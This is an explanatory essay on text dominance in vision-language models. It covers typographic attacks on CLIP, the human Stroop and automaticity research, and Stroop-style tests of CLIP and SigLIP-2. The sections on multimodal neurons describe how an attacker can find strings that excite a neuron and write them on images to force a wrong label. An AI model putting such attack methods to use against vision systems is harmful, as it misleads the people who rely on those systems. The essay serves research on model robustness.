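# Why vision-language models privilege written text over other visual evidence

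## How these models read, and what it means to prefer text

A vision-language model takes images and text as input. Some score how well a caption fits a picture, and others answer questions about a picture in sentences. When a word appears in the image, such as on a sign or a sticky note, many of these models tend to shift their answers towards that word, even where the rest of the picture contradicts it. Researchers call a misleading word placed in an image a typographic attack.

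In the first well-known case, from March 2021, Goh, Olah and colleagues stuck a note reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple and gave a photograph of it to OpenAI's CLIP model (*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*). CLIP labelled the bare apple correctly, but labelled the apple with the note as an iPod, with near certainty. When they digitally added "iPod" eight times across a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP assigned a probability of 95.5% to "iPod" and 0.2% to "meerkat".

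This was surprising because CLIP has no separate component for reading. Earlier systems that answered questions about words in pictures had one. *Towards VQA Models That Can Read* (2019) describes a model in which an optical character recognition (OCR) component reads the words and passes them to an answering module, which can choose one of them as its answer. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP only to match images to their captions, using 400 million pairs from the internet, and reading was one of the skills it learned in the process.

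### From patches to a label

CLIP is a contrastive model with an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. Radford and colleagues trained it on batches of 32,768 captioned images, adjusting both encoders so that each image's embedding moved closer to that of its own caption and further from those of the other captions in the batch. This objective doesn't specify where in the picture the evidence for a caption should come from, so if the caption mentions a stop sign, the letters S-T-O-P serve as well as the red octagon.

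Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, describe how CLIP processes an image when its image encoder is a vision transformer. The encoder first cuts the image into square patches. A 224-by-224-pixel image cut into 14-pixel squares gives 256 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector and adds information about the patch's position. It then adds another vector, the class token, which corresponds to no part of the image and starts out the same for every image. By the end, the class token must hold all the information about the image that the encoder will pass on.

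Each layer of the transformer contains several attention heads, followed by a small network that processes each position separately. The heads collect information from the image patches into the class token. Each head assigns a weight to every position, with the weights summing to one, and adds a weighted mix of transformed patch vectors to the class token. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the weights, which determine where information flows, from a fixed matrix in the head, which determines what information moves. For example, the weights might direct information from an "apple" patch to the class token, while the matrix determines that the information is redness. A patch that contains part of a letter can contribute in the same way.

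"Adds" is literal. A layer does not overwrite the vectors it receives but adds its output to them, and the running total is known as the residual stream. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the result is a plain sum:

final class token = initial class token + all attention outputs + all small-network outputs

CLIP's image representation is a sum of contributions from its layers and attention heads, so researchers can examine these separately to find which part of the model reads. Gandelsman and colleagues found that nearly all the direct effect on classification comes from the last four attention layers. They also matched the output of individual heads to short descriptions. They labelled one head in layer 22 of a large CLIP model "Letters" because its best matches were phrases like "A photo with the letter V". The label describes what the head's output tracks but doesn't establish that the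 head causes CLIP to misclassify apples. Researchers can test that by switching the head off.

Goh and colleagues worked mostly on RN50x4, an older design whose image encoder is a convolutional ResNet. The encoder has a single attention layer, at the end, rather than a stack of them, and that layer returns only a class token. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) breaks that layer's output into a sum over heads and positions in much the same way, so the account also applies to this last step.

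What remains is the score. The encoder maps the final class token into the space that images and captions share, and CLIP compares the image embedding u with a caption embedding v by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To classify a picture, the user writes a list of candidate labels, puts each into a template such as "An image of a …", and computes one similarity per label. A softmax then turns the similarities into probabilities by multiplying each by a constant, raising e to the result, and dividing by the sum of these exponentials. Radford and colleagues learned the constant during training but capped it at 100, and the documentation for OpenAI's *CLIP* code gives the scores as cosine similarities times 100.

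Because CLIP multiplies cosine similarities by 100, a small difference between them can become a large difference in probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the apple with its note has a similarity of 0.27 to "iPod" and 0.24 to "apple". Multiplied by 100, these become 27 and 24, so the odds are e^27 to e^24, which is e^3, or about 20 to 1. If these are the only two labels, CLIP gives "iPod" 95%. In a real example from the code's documentation, a sample picture gets 99.3% for "a diagram" and 0.4% for "a dog", which corresponds to a similarity difference of only about 0.055.

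So the embedding can still represent the apple even when CLIP confidently answers "iPod". The softmax also divides its 100% only among the labels on the list. If the list included "an apple with a note that says iPod", and that caption scored 0.30, it would beat plain "iPod" by 20 to 1. Soon after the 2021 paper, people tried more explicit captions like this one and found that they undid many of the attacks, at least on the few pictures they tried. The test therefore shows that the written word outweighs the fruit when the choice is between two short labels, which is a weaker claim than saying that CLIP mistakes the apple for an iPod.

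### Neurons for a thing and its name

Goh and colleagues attributed the word's influence to units in the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image encoder that respond to the same concept in pictures and in writing. They called these units multimodal neurons. Neuroscientists had reported similar neurons in the human brain in 2005, each responding to one particular person, such as Halle Berry, whether the patient saw a photograph, a drawing or the written name. One CLIP unit responds to photographs of Spider-Man and of spiders, to comic-book drawings, and to an image of the word "spider". Another responds to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". For comparison, Goh and colleagues showed a person detector from an older vision network, which responds to faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

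A unit like this passes a single number to later stages of the network, and that number alone does not indicate whether a spider or the word "spider" raised it. An attacker could therefore find a neuron that responds to some object, look up which strings also excite it, and write those strings on a picture of something else. OpenAI describes a "finance" neuron that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$".

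Goh and colleagues tried this on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The classifier labelled 95.4% of them as waste containers when "trash" was written on them, 46.5% as Siamese cats with "meow", and 36.4% as piggy banks with "$$$". None of these strings is the name of the label it triggered, so at least part of the effect depends on what the text means. The classifier was a simple one trained on CLIP's image features, with no captions to match, so the effect must arise inside the image encoder.

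Meaning is only part of the explanation, though, because CLIP's representations of a written word and the thing it names overlap only partially. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) tested this overlap using just the image encoder, by matching photographs of scenes to images of the written class names instead of text captions. The closest match was correct for 15.6% of the scenes, compared with well under 1% for guessing and 39.5% for ordinary captions.

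They also gave CLIP images of random letter strings. It picked the right string from 20,000 candidates about 62% of the time, compared with 76% for real words. A random string has no meaning for a neuron like the Spider-Man one to respond to, so some of CLIP's reading must rely on spelling alone. Goh and colleagues had also noticed hints of this, including a neuron that detects the ending "-ing".

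### When the model writes its answer

Most people who use a vision-language model today use a generative one, which joins a vision encoder to a language model and answers in words. The encoder is often CLIP or a close relative. *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open model, as directly connecting a CLIP encoder to a language model. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL processes an image. The encoder, first trained with a CLIP-style objective, produces patch vectors. A small network then converts them to the format the language model uses for tokens, the words and word fragments it normally takes in. The converted vectors enter the language model's context like any other tokens.

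The language model receives many vectors spread across the picture instead of the single summary CLIP produces, so it can in principle attend to the apple and the note separately, depending on the question. Developers also deliberately train these models to read, which CLIP learned only incidentally. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists 30 million OCR samples collected in-house and roughly 30 million synthetic ones in further languages. A model with that training ought to read the note, but it is an open question how it uses the word when asked about the fruit.

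Text can reach the model in an image or in the prompt. The "iPod" on the note arrives as pixels and passes through patches, encoder and connector, and blur or an odd font can damage it on the way. The same word typed into the prompt arrives intact as tokens, the form the language model learned from. Sun (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, reports that models often do worse on the same content when it comes as an image, mainly because they are less likely to reason step by step about it, rather than because they misread the words.

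### What is in conflict with what

Text dominance is a model's tendency to answer according to the text when the text and other visual evidence disagree. The term is ambiguous unless one specifies which text, and the literature uses it or similar names for at least three different kinds of conflict.

In the apple example, a written word conflicts with a pictured object. The two mostly occupy different patches, so a model could answer correctly by giving the note's patches little weight. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) have since released datasets for testing models on typographic attacks.

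A written word can also conflict with its own ink colour, as when the word RED appears in blue. The Stroop task, a classic of experimental psychology, uses such words. Ignoring part of the picture doesn't help here, because the same strokes carry both the word and the colour. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave this task to contrastive and generative models in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*. They scored the word and the ink separately for the contrastive models, with one set of captions like "The text says blue" and another like "The text is written in red". They note that earlier work had mostly looked at conflicts between an image and a prompt, and that much less is known about conflicts within one image.

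*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) studies conflicts between text in the prompt and an image. In one example, the model is asked "What color is the sky?" and given a passage describing a gray, overcast sky with a picture of a clear blue one. The test measures which source the model gives more weight, and neither answer counts as correct. Some of the images are documents, so the answer the image supports may itself be written text. A model that sides with the image is then following text in the image over text in the prompt. A finding that models "trust text over vision" may therefore not show how they treat a sign in a photograph, or may even suggest that they give the sign less weight than the prompt.

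Only conflicts within a single image, between a word and an object or between a word and the colour of its ink, directly test whether models privilege written text. Conflicts between an image and the prompt are indirect evidence, because the prompt's text never passes through the vision encoder and so cannot show that the encoder gives letters too much weight. They can show whether the language model favours words once it receives them, which is one possible explanation for the apple example.

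### Reading, influence and the inability to ignore

Three claims about a model are easily confused but need different tests: that it can read, that what it reads influences its other answers, and that it cannot ignore what it reads. To test reading, one asks the model what the word is. To test influence, one asks about something else and compares its answers on congruent items, where word and picture agree, with its answers on incongruent items, where they conflict. To show that the model cannot ignore the word, one must make clear that the word is irrelevant and find that it still shifts the answer.

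A model might read text perfectly and still not be influenced by it when the question is about the fruit. This would be selective text use, which is presumably what people want from a system that also has to read medicine labels and road signs. A model that does poorly on the apple may be reading too much or may not be selective enough about when to use what it reads, and these problems have different remedies.

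The iPod experiment shows that written text influences CLIP, but not that CLIP is unable to ignore it. CLIP could not have been told to disregard the note, because a contrastive model takes captions rather than instructions. The nearest equivalent is to restrict the captions to the property in question, as Teker and colleagues did with ink colour. With a generative model, one can write "ignore the written word" in the prompt and see whether the model does so.

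Psychologists discuss this issue in people as automaticity, the degree to which a process runs without intention, resists suppression and needs little attention. Goh and colleagues drew the comparison and gave CLIP Stroop images to classify by colour. People slow down when the word and the colour conflict, and make somewhat more mistakes. CLIP cannot take longer over a hard image, so the conflict shows up entirely as errors, and its error rate was very high.

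## What experiments show about automatic reading in humans

In the Stroop task, a conflicting word makes it much harder to name the ink colour, but a conflicting ink colour hardly affects reading the word. *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions* (Stroop, 1935) measured both effects with sheets of 100 colour names, each printed in a colour other than the one it named. The colours were red, blue, green, brown and purple.

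In one experiment, 70 college students read colour words aloud as fast as they could, correcting their mistakes. They took an average of 43.3 seconds to read a sheet printed in conflicting inks and 41.0 seconds to read the same words in black. In another experiment, 100 students ignored the words and named the ink colours. This took them 110.3 seconds a sheet, 74% longer than the 63.3 seconds they took to name the colours of solid squares. MacLeod (1991), in *Half a Century of Research on the Stroop Effect*, reports repeating both experiments some fifty years later with nearly the same times: 41.6 and 41.2 seconds for reading, and 102.3 and 59.8 seconds for naming.

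Stroop thought the difference came from training. Adults have read far more words than they have named colours, and they nearly always respond to a word by reading it, while they may respond to a colour by naming it, admiring it, reaching for it or avoiding it. To test the effect of practice, he had 32 students spend eight days naming the ink colours of words that spelled other colours. Their time for 50 words fell from 49.6 to 32.8 seconds. They became only 4 seconds faster at naming colours without words, so most of the gain came from handling the conflict better.

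After eight days of practice, the students also took longer to read 50 words printed in conflicting inks, 34.8 seconds compared with 19.4 before. The colours had begun to interfere with reading the words, which psychologists now call a reverse Stroop effect. The effect faded quickly, and a day later the students took 22.0 seconds, close to their original time.

### Words printed on pictures

By 1991 researchers had published more than 700 articles on the Stroop task, from which MacLeod extracted 18 findings that any theory has to explain. Several of these indicate that the word's meaning matters as well as its letters. Words unrelated to colour interfere very little. Interference grows as the meaning gets closer to colour, and is greatest when the word is one of the possible answers. In bilingual people, a word in one language disrupts colour naming in the other, typically about 75% as much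 as a word in the same language does.

In the human task most similar to the apple with the note on it, people name the object in a line drawing that has a word printed on it. In 1975 Rosinski, Golinkoff and Kukish found the same asymmetry as with colours. A wrong word slowed picture naming substantially, while a wrong picture had only a small effect on reading. A matching word makes naming faster. Non-words interfere less than real words, and unpronounceable ones interfere even less.

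Pictures allow finer tests of meaning than a handful of colours do. The word "ankle" on a picture of a hand causes more interference than an unrelated word, presumably because both are body parts and compete as names. But "cheese" on a picture of a mouse causes no more interference than an unrelated word, although people strongly associate the two. So interference doesn't simply increase with how closely the word and the picture are related. Spelling also matters: a word that shares letters with the picture's name, such as "bomb" on a picture of a comb, interferes less.

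In colour experiments, interference shrinks but doesn't disappear when the word sits beside a patch of colour instead of being coloured itself. MacLeod treated colour and picture tasks together because their results looked so similar, but warned that nobody had shown that they measure the same mental process. He suggested checking whether people who show strong interference in one also show it in the other.

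### What would make reading automatic

The oldest explanation is that skilled reading is automatic. In 1886 the psychologist James McKeen Cattell noticed that people name objects and colours more slowly than they read the corresponding words. He proposed that reading had become automatic through repetition, while for colours and pictures "we must by a voluntary effort choose the name".

Cattell's explanation adds another property of automatic processes, which is that they develop through practice. A process can have some of these properties without the rest. For example, it could start unintentionally but still need attention to finish, or need little attention but be easy to stop.

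LaBerge and Samuels (1974), in *Toward a theory of automatic information processing in reading*, focused on attention and practice. They described reading as a series of stages in which visual, phonological (sound-based) and episodic memory systems transform what the eye takes in until the reader understands it. People have to learn each stage, and can learn it either to accuracy, where they get it right but have to pay attention, or to automaticity, where they get it right without attention. A child who has to work out each letter has little attention left for the sentence, whereas a fluent reader can give nearly all their attention to the meaning.

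This account implies that fluent readers doing the Stroop task will process the word even while attending to the ink. Posner and Snyder made this argument explicit in 1975, assuming that word reading is automatic, that colour naming is under voluntary control, and that two conflicting outputs slow the response. These assumptions explain why the word interferes with naming the ink more than the ink interferes with reading the word. People read the word even when their task is to name the ink, but they have no reason to name the ink when their task is to read.

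If practice makes reading automatic, interference should depend on reading skill, and in children it does. First-graders show little interference. It peaks around the second and third grades, when children are becoming competent readers, and then declines until about the age of 60. The rise fits the theory, but the long decline is harder to explain, since people keep practising reading throughout those years. *Stroop interference depends also on the level of automaticity of the to-be-interfered process* (2019) points out that such comparisons are hard to interpret because children who read better are usually also older. As its title suggests, interference also depends on how automatic colour naming is, so if children get better at naming colours too, the word may disrupt it less.

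In 1979, Ehri and Wilce partly separated reading skill from age by giving first- and second-graders a short course of training on particular words, then printing those words on pictures. Interference increased while the children were learning to read the words. Once they knew the words, further training made them read faster and reduced the interference.

Adults can also read a letter involuntarily long before they are well practised at reading it. In 1977 Regan taught English speakers the names of some Armenian letters. She then showed them large letters made up of small ones and asked them to name the small letters. The large letters interfered just as much when they were newly learned Armenian letters as when they were English ones.

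### A race between the word and the colour

A rival explanation relies only on speed. People read a colour word about 200 milliseconds faster than they name a colour. If both processes run in parallel but the speaker can produce only one response at a time, the word is ready first and the speaker has to discard it before naming the colour. The colour's name is ready too late to interfere with reading. MacLeod found that this account could explain 15 of his 18 findings, with some extra assumptions.

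The speed explanation fails on its most direct predictions. If words interfere only because they are processed faster than colours, giving the colour a head start should reverse the interference. Glaser and Glaser tested this in 1982 by showing a patch of colour up to 400 milliseconds before the word, about twice the usual gap, but the colour still didn't interfere with reading. In 1984, Dunbar and MacLeod made the words harder to read by turning them to unusual orientations, and the words still interfered just as much.

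### The pathway-strength model

Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, proposed that speed and interference both result from the strength of the connections that carry a signal through the brain. They built a small neural network to show how this could work.

The network has one pathway for ink colours and one for words. Each begins with an input unit for red and another for green, and passes through a layer of intermediate units. Both pathways end at the same two output units, which stand for the answers "red" and "green". At each time step t, every unit j after the input layer adds up the activations a of the units that feed into it, multiplying each by the strength w of the connection:

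net_j(t) = Σ_i a_i(t) · w_ij

The unit then averages this input over time, so that activity builds up gradually, and converts the average into an activation between 0 and 1:

avg_j(t) = r · net_j(t) + (1 − r) · avg_j(t − 1)

a_j(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−avg_j(t)))

The constant r sets how quickly the unit responds. Each possible answer has a counter, which gains a random amount at every step. The mean of that amount is 0.1 times the difference between the activation of the answer's output unit and that of its rival. The network answers when one counter reaches 1, and the number of steps this takes represents reaction time.

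Cohen and colleagues trained the network on words ten times as often as on colours. Training strengthened the connections that reduced errors, so the word pathway ended up stronger. Each training example contained either a word or a colour, never both, so the two cues never conflicted during training. Any interference in the finished network must therefore come from unequal practice.

Two more units represent the instructions, one for naming colours and one for reading words. Each makes its own pathway more responsive without favouring either answer. This works because the curve in the last equation is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Every intermediate unit has a constant input of −4, which holds it near the flat bottom, where extra input has little effect. The instruction to name colours adds 4 to the input of the units in the colour pathway, which moves them to the steep part,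 while the word units stay where they are.

Suppose the network receives the word GREEN in red ink. Cohen and colleagues report that, after training, an input unit's connection to the matching intermediate unit had a strength of 2.63 in the word pathway and 2.20 in the colour pathway. Ignoring random noise, the intermediate units settle at these activations:

| Pathway | With attention | Without attention |
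|---|---|---|
| Word | input 2.63, activation 0.93 | input 2.63 − 4 = −1.37, activation 0.20 |
| Colour | input 2.20, activation 0.90 | input 2.20 − 4 = −1.80, activation 0.14 |

When the task is to name the ink, the red ink produces an activation of 0.90, but the unattended word still produces 0.20. That is enough to push the network towards "green" and delay the correct answer, but not to change it. When the task is to read the word, the unattended colour produces only 0.14. The word pathway also has stronger connections from the intermediate units to the outputs, which widens the gap. So the word interferes with the colour much more than the colour interferes with the word, even though both pathways work in the same way.

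The curve also helps explain another of MacLeod's 18 findings, that a conflicting word slows people down more than a matching word speeds them up. In an invented example, the correct output unit has a net input of 2, and the word adds or subtracts 1. A matching word raises the activation from 0.88 to 0.95, but a conflicting word lowers it to 0.73. The same mechanism produces both effects, yet the drop is about twice the rise.

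The model doesn't fit all the experimental results. When the word appears well before the colour, people show less interference, but the model shows more. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people get used to the word, which their model doesn't do. They also adjusted the strength of attention between simulations to match the size of the effects in different experiments. MacLeod thought the model could account for all 18 findings, but Cohen and colleagues had simulated only some of them.

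### Teaching people a new source of interference

The best evidence that practice can determine which cue interferes comes from an experiment that MacLeod and Dunbar published in 1988, which used shapes instead of written words. Cohen and colleagues designed their model largely to explain it. Participants learned to call four unfamiliar shapes "green", "pink", "orange" and "blue". They then saw the shapes in colours that could conflict with these names, such as the "green" shape in pink, and had to name either the shape or the colour.

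After one day of practice, with 72 trials for each shape, the colours interfered with naming the shapes, but the shapes did not affect colour naming. After five days and 504 trials, each interfered with naming the other. After 20 days and 2,520 trials, the shapes interfered strongly with colour naming, and the colours had little or no effect on naming the shapes. Colour naming therefore looked automatic at the start of the experiment and voluntary by the end.

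This is hard to explain with two fixed categories of process. Colour naming suffers interference in the ordinary Stroop task because it is the weaker skill, but it interferes with newly learned shape names because it is stronger than they are. Cohen and colleagues reproduced this reversal by adding a third pathway, for shapes, to their trained network. The network was at first much slower than people, so they also gave it a slower, indirect route to represent the general-purpose thinking that people use in new tasks. Its improvement then closely matched people's.

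Cohen and colleagues write that by day 20 of the experiment people named the shapes slightly faster than the colours, whereas MacLeod writes that shape naming never became the faster task. Either way, the speeds were close. If interference depended on a simple race, it would have been roughly equal in both directions, but it wasn't.

A more serious doubt is whether findings about shapes apply to words. Blais and Besner note an argument by Roelofs that interference between colours and shapes is fundamentally different from interference between colours and words. The dominance of words may also be harder to reverse. In a later training study, MacLeod gave people five or ten days of practice in naming colours. The words interfered less afterwards, but the colours still didn't interfere with reading. A strength model can allow for this result, since a few days' practice is very little compared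 with years of reading, but the complete reversal seen with shapes has not been demonstrated with words.

### Whether people can stop reading

Shifting attention can change the Stroop effect, which suggests that reading needs some attention. In 1983 Kahneman and Chajczyk showed people a patch of colour with a conflicting word above or below it. Adding a second, unrelated word to the display reduced the interference, as expected if the two words competed for attention. People also pay more attention to the words when an experiment includes many congruent items, and they then show more interference on the incongruent ones.

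In 1997, Besner, Stolz and Boutilier called the automaticity of reading a myth. They coloured just one letter of each word, rather than the whole word, and asked people to identify that colour. The Stroop effect became smaller, and in one case vanished. They concluded that people don't always process a word's meaning when they see it, and that the task affects how fully they do so. Experiments on priming, in which one word speeds up the response to a related word, suggest the same. When people have to search the first word for a particular letter, it speeds up responses to related words much less, or not at all, but still speeds up the response when the same word is repeated. People seem to register the word without making much use of its meaning.

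Neely and Kahan replied that colouring one letter may narrow attention so much that people don't combine the letters into a word. The claim that reading is automatic doesn't require people to understand a word they haven't properly seen. The objection is fair, but it implies that reading depends on where attention goes.

Augustinova, Ferrand and colleagues questioned whether colouring a single letter stops people from processing a word's meaning. They used words associated with a colour, such as "sky", which can slow people down by suggesting blue but isn't itself one of the possible answers. Colouring a single letter reduced the ordinary Stroop effect but left the interference from these associated words intact. Learned links between a word and an ink colour also still have an effect. Repeatedly pairing a word with the same wrong colour increases its interference, even when only one letter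 is coloured.

Suggestion produces the largest reductions in Stroop interference. In 2002 Raz and colleagues hypnotised people and told them that, on a later signal, the words would look like meaningless symbols in a foreign language. The interference disappeared in highly suggestible people but not in less suggestible people. Other laboratories have since confirmed that such suggestions reduce interference, though often without eliminating it. Raz's group also obtained a similar reduction by suggestion without hypnosis.

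But these people may still have been reading. When Augustinova and Ferrand repeated the suggestion with colour-associated words, the ordinary effect shrank but the interference from meaning remained. The most likely interpretation is that suggestion helps people reject the word as an answer after they have understood it. Suggestion also works best in a minority of people, so it is better evidence of what is possible than of how most people read.

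This evidence fits Kahneman and Chajczyk's term "partly automatic" better than it fits the view that reading is fully automatic or not automatic at all. Skilled readers usually process a word they have been told to ignore, but how much it affects them depends on where they attend and what they expect. The strength model is consistent with this because, in the model, attention changes how much of the unattended signal gets through.

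### Where the brain reads

Brain imaging has identified a region, called the visual word form area, that becomes specialised for written words. It lies on the underside of the brain towards the back, usually on the left, in the part of the visual system that also recognises faces and objects.

*Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks* (Agrawal and Dehaene, 2024) summarises how the visual word form area, a brain region that forms as people learn to read, responds to text. It responds more strongly to scripts the reader knows than to unfamiliar ones. It responds in much the same way to a word in capitals or lower case and in different parts of the visual field, but it distinguishes RANGE from ANGER, which contain the same letters in a different order.

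Damage to this part of the brain, or to the connections that supply it with visual information, can cause pure alexia. People with this condition can no longer read fluently, but they can still speak, understand speech and write, and they can usually recognise and name objects. They may be unable to read back a sentence they have just written. Many can still work out a word letter by letter, so each extra letter adds time. In 2006 Gaillard and colleagues described a patient who read in this slow way after epilepsy surgery close to the word area but could still recognise other kinds of picture.

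Pure alexia indicates that fluent reading depends on tissue that is largely unnecessary for naming objects. Researchers still dispute how specialised that tissue is. Price and Devlin argued in 2003 that the area also responds to pictures and is active in tasks that involve no reading, and some patients with pure alexia have subtle difficulties with other complex images. Because strokes rarely damage only one small area, it is hard to tell whether a patient has lost a mechanism specific to reading or a more general ability that reading relies on especially heavily.

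Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so the brain's reading area can hardly have evolved for reading. Dehaene and Cohen's neuronal recycling hypothesis is that learning to read repurposes part of the visual system that evolved to recognise objects and faces. That region can already recognise shapes despite changes in size and position, and it detects the kinds of line junction found in letters. Its connections to language areas may help explain why the reading area is in roughly the same place in different people.

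### Networks that learn to read

In 2021, Hannagan, Agrawal and colleagues tested the recycling idea by simulating it in a convolutional neural network, a type of image-recognition model whose layers roughly correspond to successive areas of the visual system. They trained the network first to classify pictures and then to recognise written words. A small group of units became selective for words. When the researchers disabled these units, the network got worse at reading in particular, a rough equivalent of pure alexia.

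Agrawal and Dehaene extended the work to several scripts. Their network first learned 1,000 categories of picture. "Literate" versions then trained on the same pictures plus 1,000 written words, which varied in font, size, case and position, while "illiterate" versions trained for the same time on pictures alone. The literate networks recognised 88.2% of test words in French, 87.5% in English and 92.2% in Chinese. Learning to read barely reduced their object recognition accuracy, which went from 36.8% to 36.4%.

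In the second-to-last layer, the illiterate networks averaged about four units that responded more strongly to written words than to faces, objects and other pictures. The literate networks had between 40 and 100. Most of these units responded most strongly to the script the network had learned, but some also responded to other scripts, much as the human area does. In a network trained on both English and French, nearly all the word units responded to both languages. In one trained on English and Chinese, 84% of the English units also responded to Chinese, and 75% of the Chinese units also responded to English.

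The networks also suggest how a visual system could tell FORM from FROM wherever the word appears. Agrawal and Dehaene moved a unit's preferred letter within a string and the whole string across the image. In the first layer, every letter-selective unit they tested responded to its letter only at a fixed place in the image. In the second-to-last layer, 83.1% responded to their letter at a particular place in the word, such as first or last, wherever the word was. The intermediate layers contained units that detected a letter next to a blank space, and so located it relative to the edge of the word. Later units pooled signals from many of these, so their responses depended less on where the word was in the image.

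These simulations make it plausible that ordinary visual learning can produce a reading system that wasn't built in, and that a fairly small group of units can do the reading. They are much less informative about interference, because the training words appeared on plain backgrounds and each image had a single correct answer, either a word or an object. The networks also had no equivalent of the instruction units in Cohen and colleagues' model, so they couldn't switch between reading a word and naming the object behind it.

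## Stroop tests given to vision-language models

When a colour word is printed in a different colour, CLIP identifies the word almost perfectly but usually gets the ink colour wrong. Teker and colleagues measured this with 100 images, each showing a single word on a white background. They printed ten colour words in each of the ten colours they name, making ten congruent images and 90 incongruent ones. They compared every image with ten captions about the word and, separately, with ten about the ink, each time taking the caption with the highest similarity as the model's answer.

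On the congruent images, CLIP and SigLIP-2, a newer contrastive model from Google, made no mistakes. That is weak evidence that they see the ink, because a model could choose "written in red" just by reading the word. On the incongruent images, reading the word gives the wrong ink, and the scores came apart:

| Model | Correct word | Correct ink |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 97.8% | 20.0% |
| SigLIP-2 | 100% | 5.6% |

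A model that couldn't detect the ink colour and chose at random among the ten captions would average 10%. SigLIP-2 scored below that, so it must have chosen particular wrong captions more often than chance, presumably the ones that named the written colour.

The result held on a larger set of 23,338 images with varied backgrounds, brightness and saturation, where CLIP got 99.5% of the words right and 15.9% of the ink colours. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell, 2025) had already reported much the same for a ResNet version of CLIP. On white backgrounds, that model named the ink colour for 16.7% of images and the written colour for 81.1%. On coloured backgrounds, it named the written colour for 59.5%, the background colour for 38.0% and the ink colour for 2.35%.

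The same model did well when the picture contained no words. It was shown a coloured shape on a background of another colour, with captions about the shape's colour, and was right 83% of the time when neither colour was black, white or grey. So CLIP can represent colour well enough to answer such questions, and the difficulty arises when the coloured thing is a word.

CLIP matched pictures to their text less often when the pictures were more realistic. Teker and colleagues list ten computer-generated signs and icons, of which CLIP matched five to their text and five to their colour. It matched a green STOP sign to its colour, but matched a "LEFT" sign with a right-pointing arrow to its text. Ten selected pictures cannot establish a rate, and some, such as a red EXIT sign, contain no obvious conflict.

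### Letters or meaning

If reading causes the errors, making the word harder to read should reduce them, and in CLIP it did. As the contrast between letters and background fell from high to medium to low, the share of incongruent images that CLIP matched to the ink colour rose from 12% to 17% to 32%. It reached 100% when the letters blended into the background, though by then little except the colour was visible. The word also had less influence when its letters were so large that they ran off the edge of the image. SigLIP-2, however, read every word correctly at every size.

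Teker and colleagues also replaced the colour words with scrambled strings such as GRIV, keeping the font, size, position and ink the same. CLIP then chose the ink colour for about 78% of the images. In another 10%, its answer matched both the ink and the string, because the string resembled the name of the ink colour, such as BLIR in blue. Only 5.6% of answers named the colour that the string resembled instead of the ink colour, such as "green" for GRIV printed in red.

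Scrambling the word's letters removes most of the errors, but it removes both the word's meaning and its spelling match with a caption, so either could cause the interference. CLIP could match a picture of the word GREEN to the caption "The text is written in green color" by spelling alone. It could not do this for GRIV, which appeared in none of the captions on the list.

A second control separates these explanations. The researchers printed the made-up word "zarp" in all ten inks and added "zarp" to the list of colours that CLIP could choose. CLIP chose "zarp" every time, so even a meaningless word overrode the ink colour when it was one of the available answers. People also suffer most interference from words that are possible answers, but a person asked for an ink colour would be unlikely to answer "zarp".

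Meaning may still contribute. Wang and Ma (2025) tested this in *Textural or Textual* with pairs of written words that look different but mean the same, such as "sofa" and "couch", and pairs that look alike but differ in meaning. At each layer, they measured the intrinsic dimension of the words' representations, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. In the later layers this number fell and the model became better at distinguishing meanings, but most of that improvement came from distinguishing spellings. The representations separated clearly by meaning only in the final block of the network.

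The encoder therefore seems to treat a written word as a visual pattern for most of its depth. Wang and Ma also found that fine-tuning only the last block made the model more resistant to typographic attacks, which suggests that much of the interference arises in that block or at least passes through it. This is compatible with the earlier experiment in which the word "meow" caused photographs of other things to be classified as Siamese cats. That error requires some link between the word and the animal, and the classifier worked from the encoder's output, after meaning emerges. Spelling alone can cause interference when a label contains the written word, but otherwise the interference must depend on the word's meaning.

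### Word and ink in CLIP's embeddings

Teker and colleagues looked for the origin of the bias in CLIP's image embeddings. They used three sets of ten images: solid colours without text, words in grey, and words in colour. For every pair of images within a set, they calculated a dissimilarity, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. This gave a ten-by-ten matrix D for each set. They then subtracted the matrices:

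ΔWord = D(coloured words) − D(solid colours)

ΔInk = D(coloured words) − D(grey words)

Suppose, as an invented example, that solid red and solid blue have a dissimilarity of 0.10, while RED in red and BLUE in blue have a dissimilarity of 0.25. The ΔWord entry for this pair is then 0.15, because adding the words increased their dissimilarity by that much. In the real matrices, ΔWord had larger positive values than ΔInk, so adding words to colours changed the embeddings more than adding colours to words.

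The subtraction isolates each feature only roughly. Replacing a solid colour with a coloured word adds the word but also removes most of the colour, while replacing a grey word with a coloured one adds colour only to a few thin strokes. Part of the difference between the two matrices may therefore come from how little of the picture the ink covers, as in any Stroop image. Stroop compared his coloured words with small solid squares for a similar reason, and word-sized coloured blocks would have made a better baseline here.

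The researchers then tried steering, which means editing an embedding and observing how the scores change. To get a vector for the word BLUE, they averaged the embeddings of images containing that word, keeping only the dimensions that varied little across those images. They did the same for each ink color. To change the word RED to BLUE in an image, they subtracted the RED vector from the image's embedding and added the BLUE vector. They counted an edit as successful if the edited embedding was closer to the caption for the new concept than to the caption for the old one.

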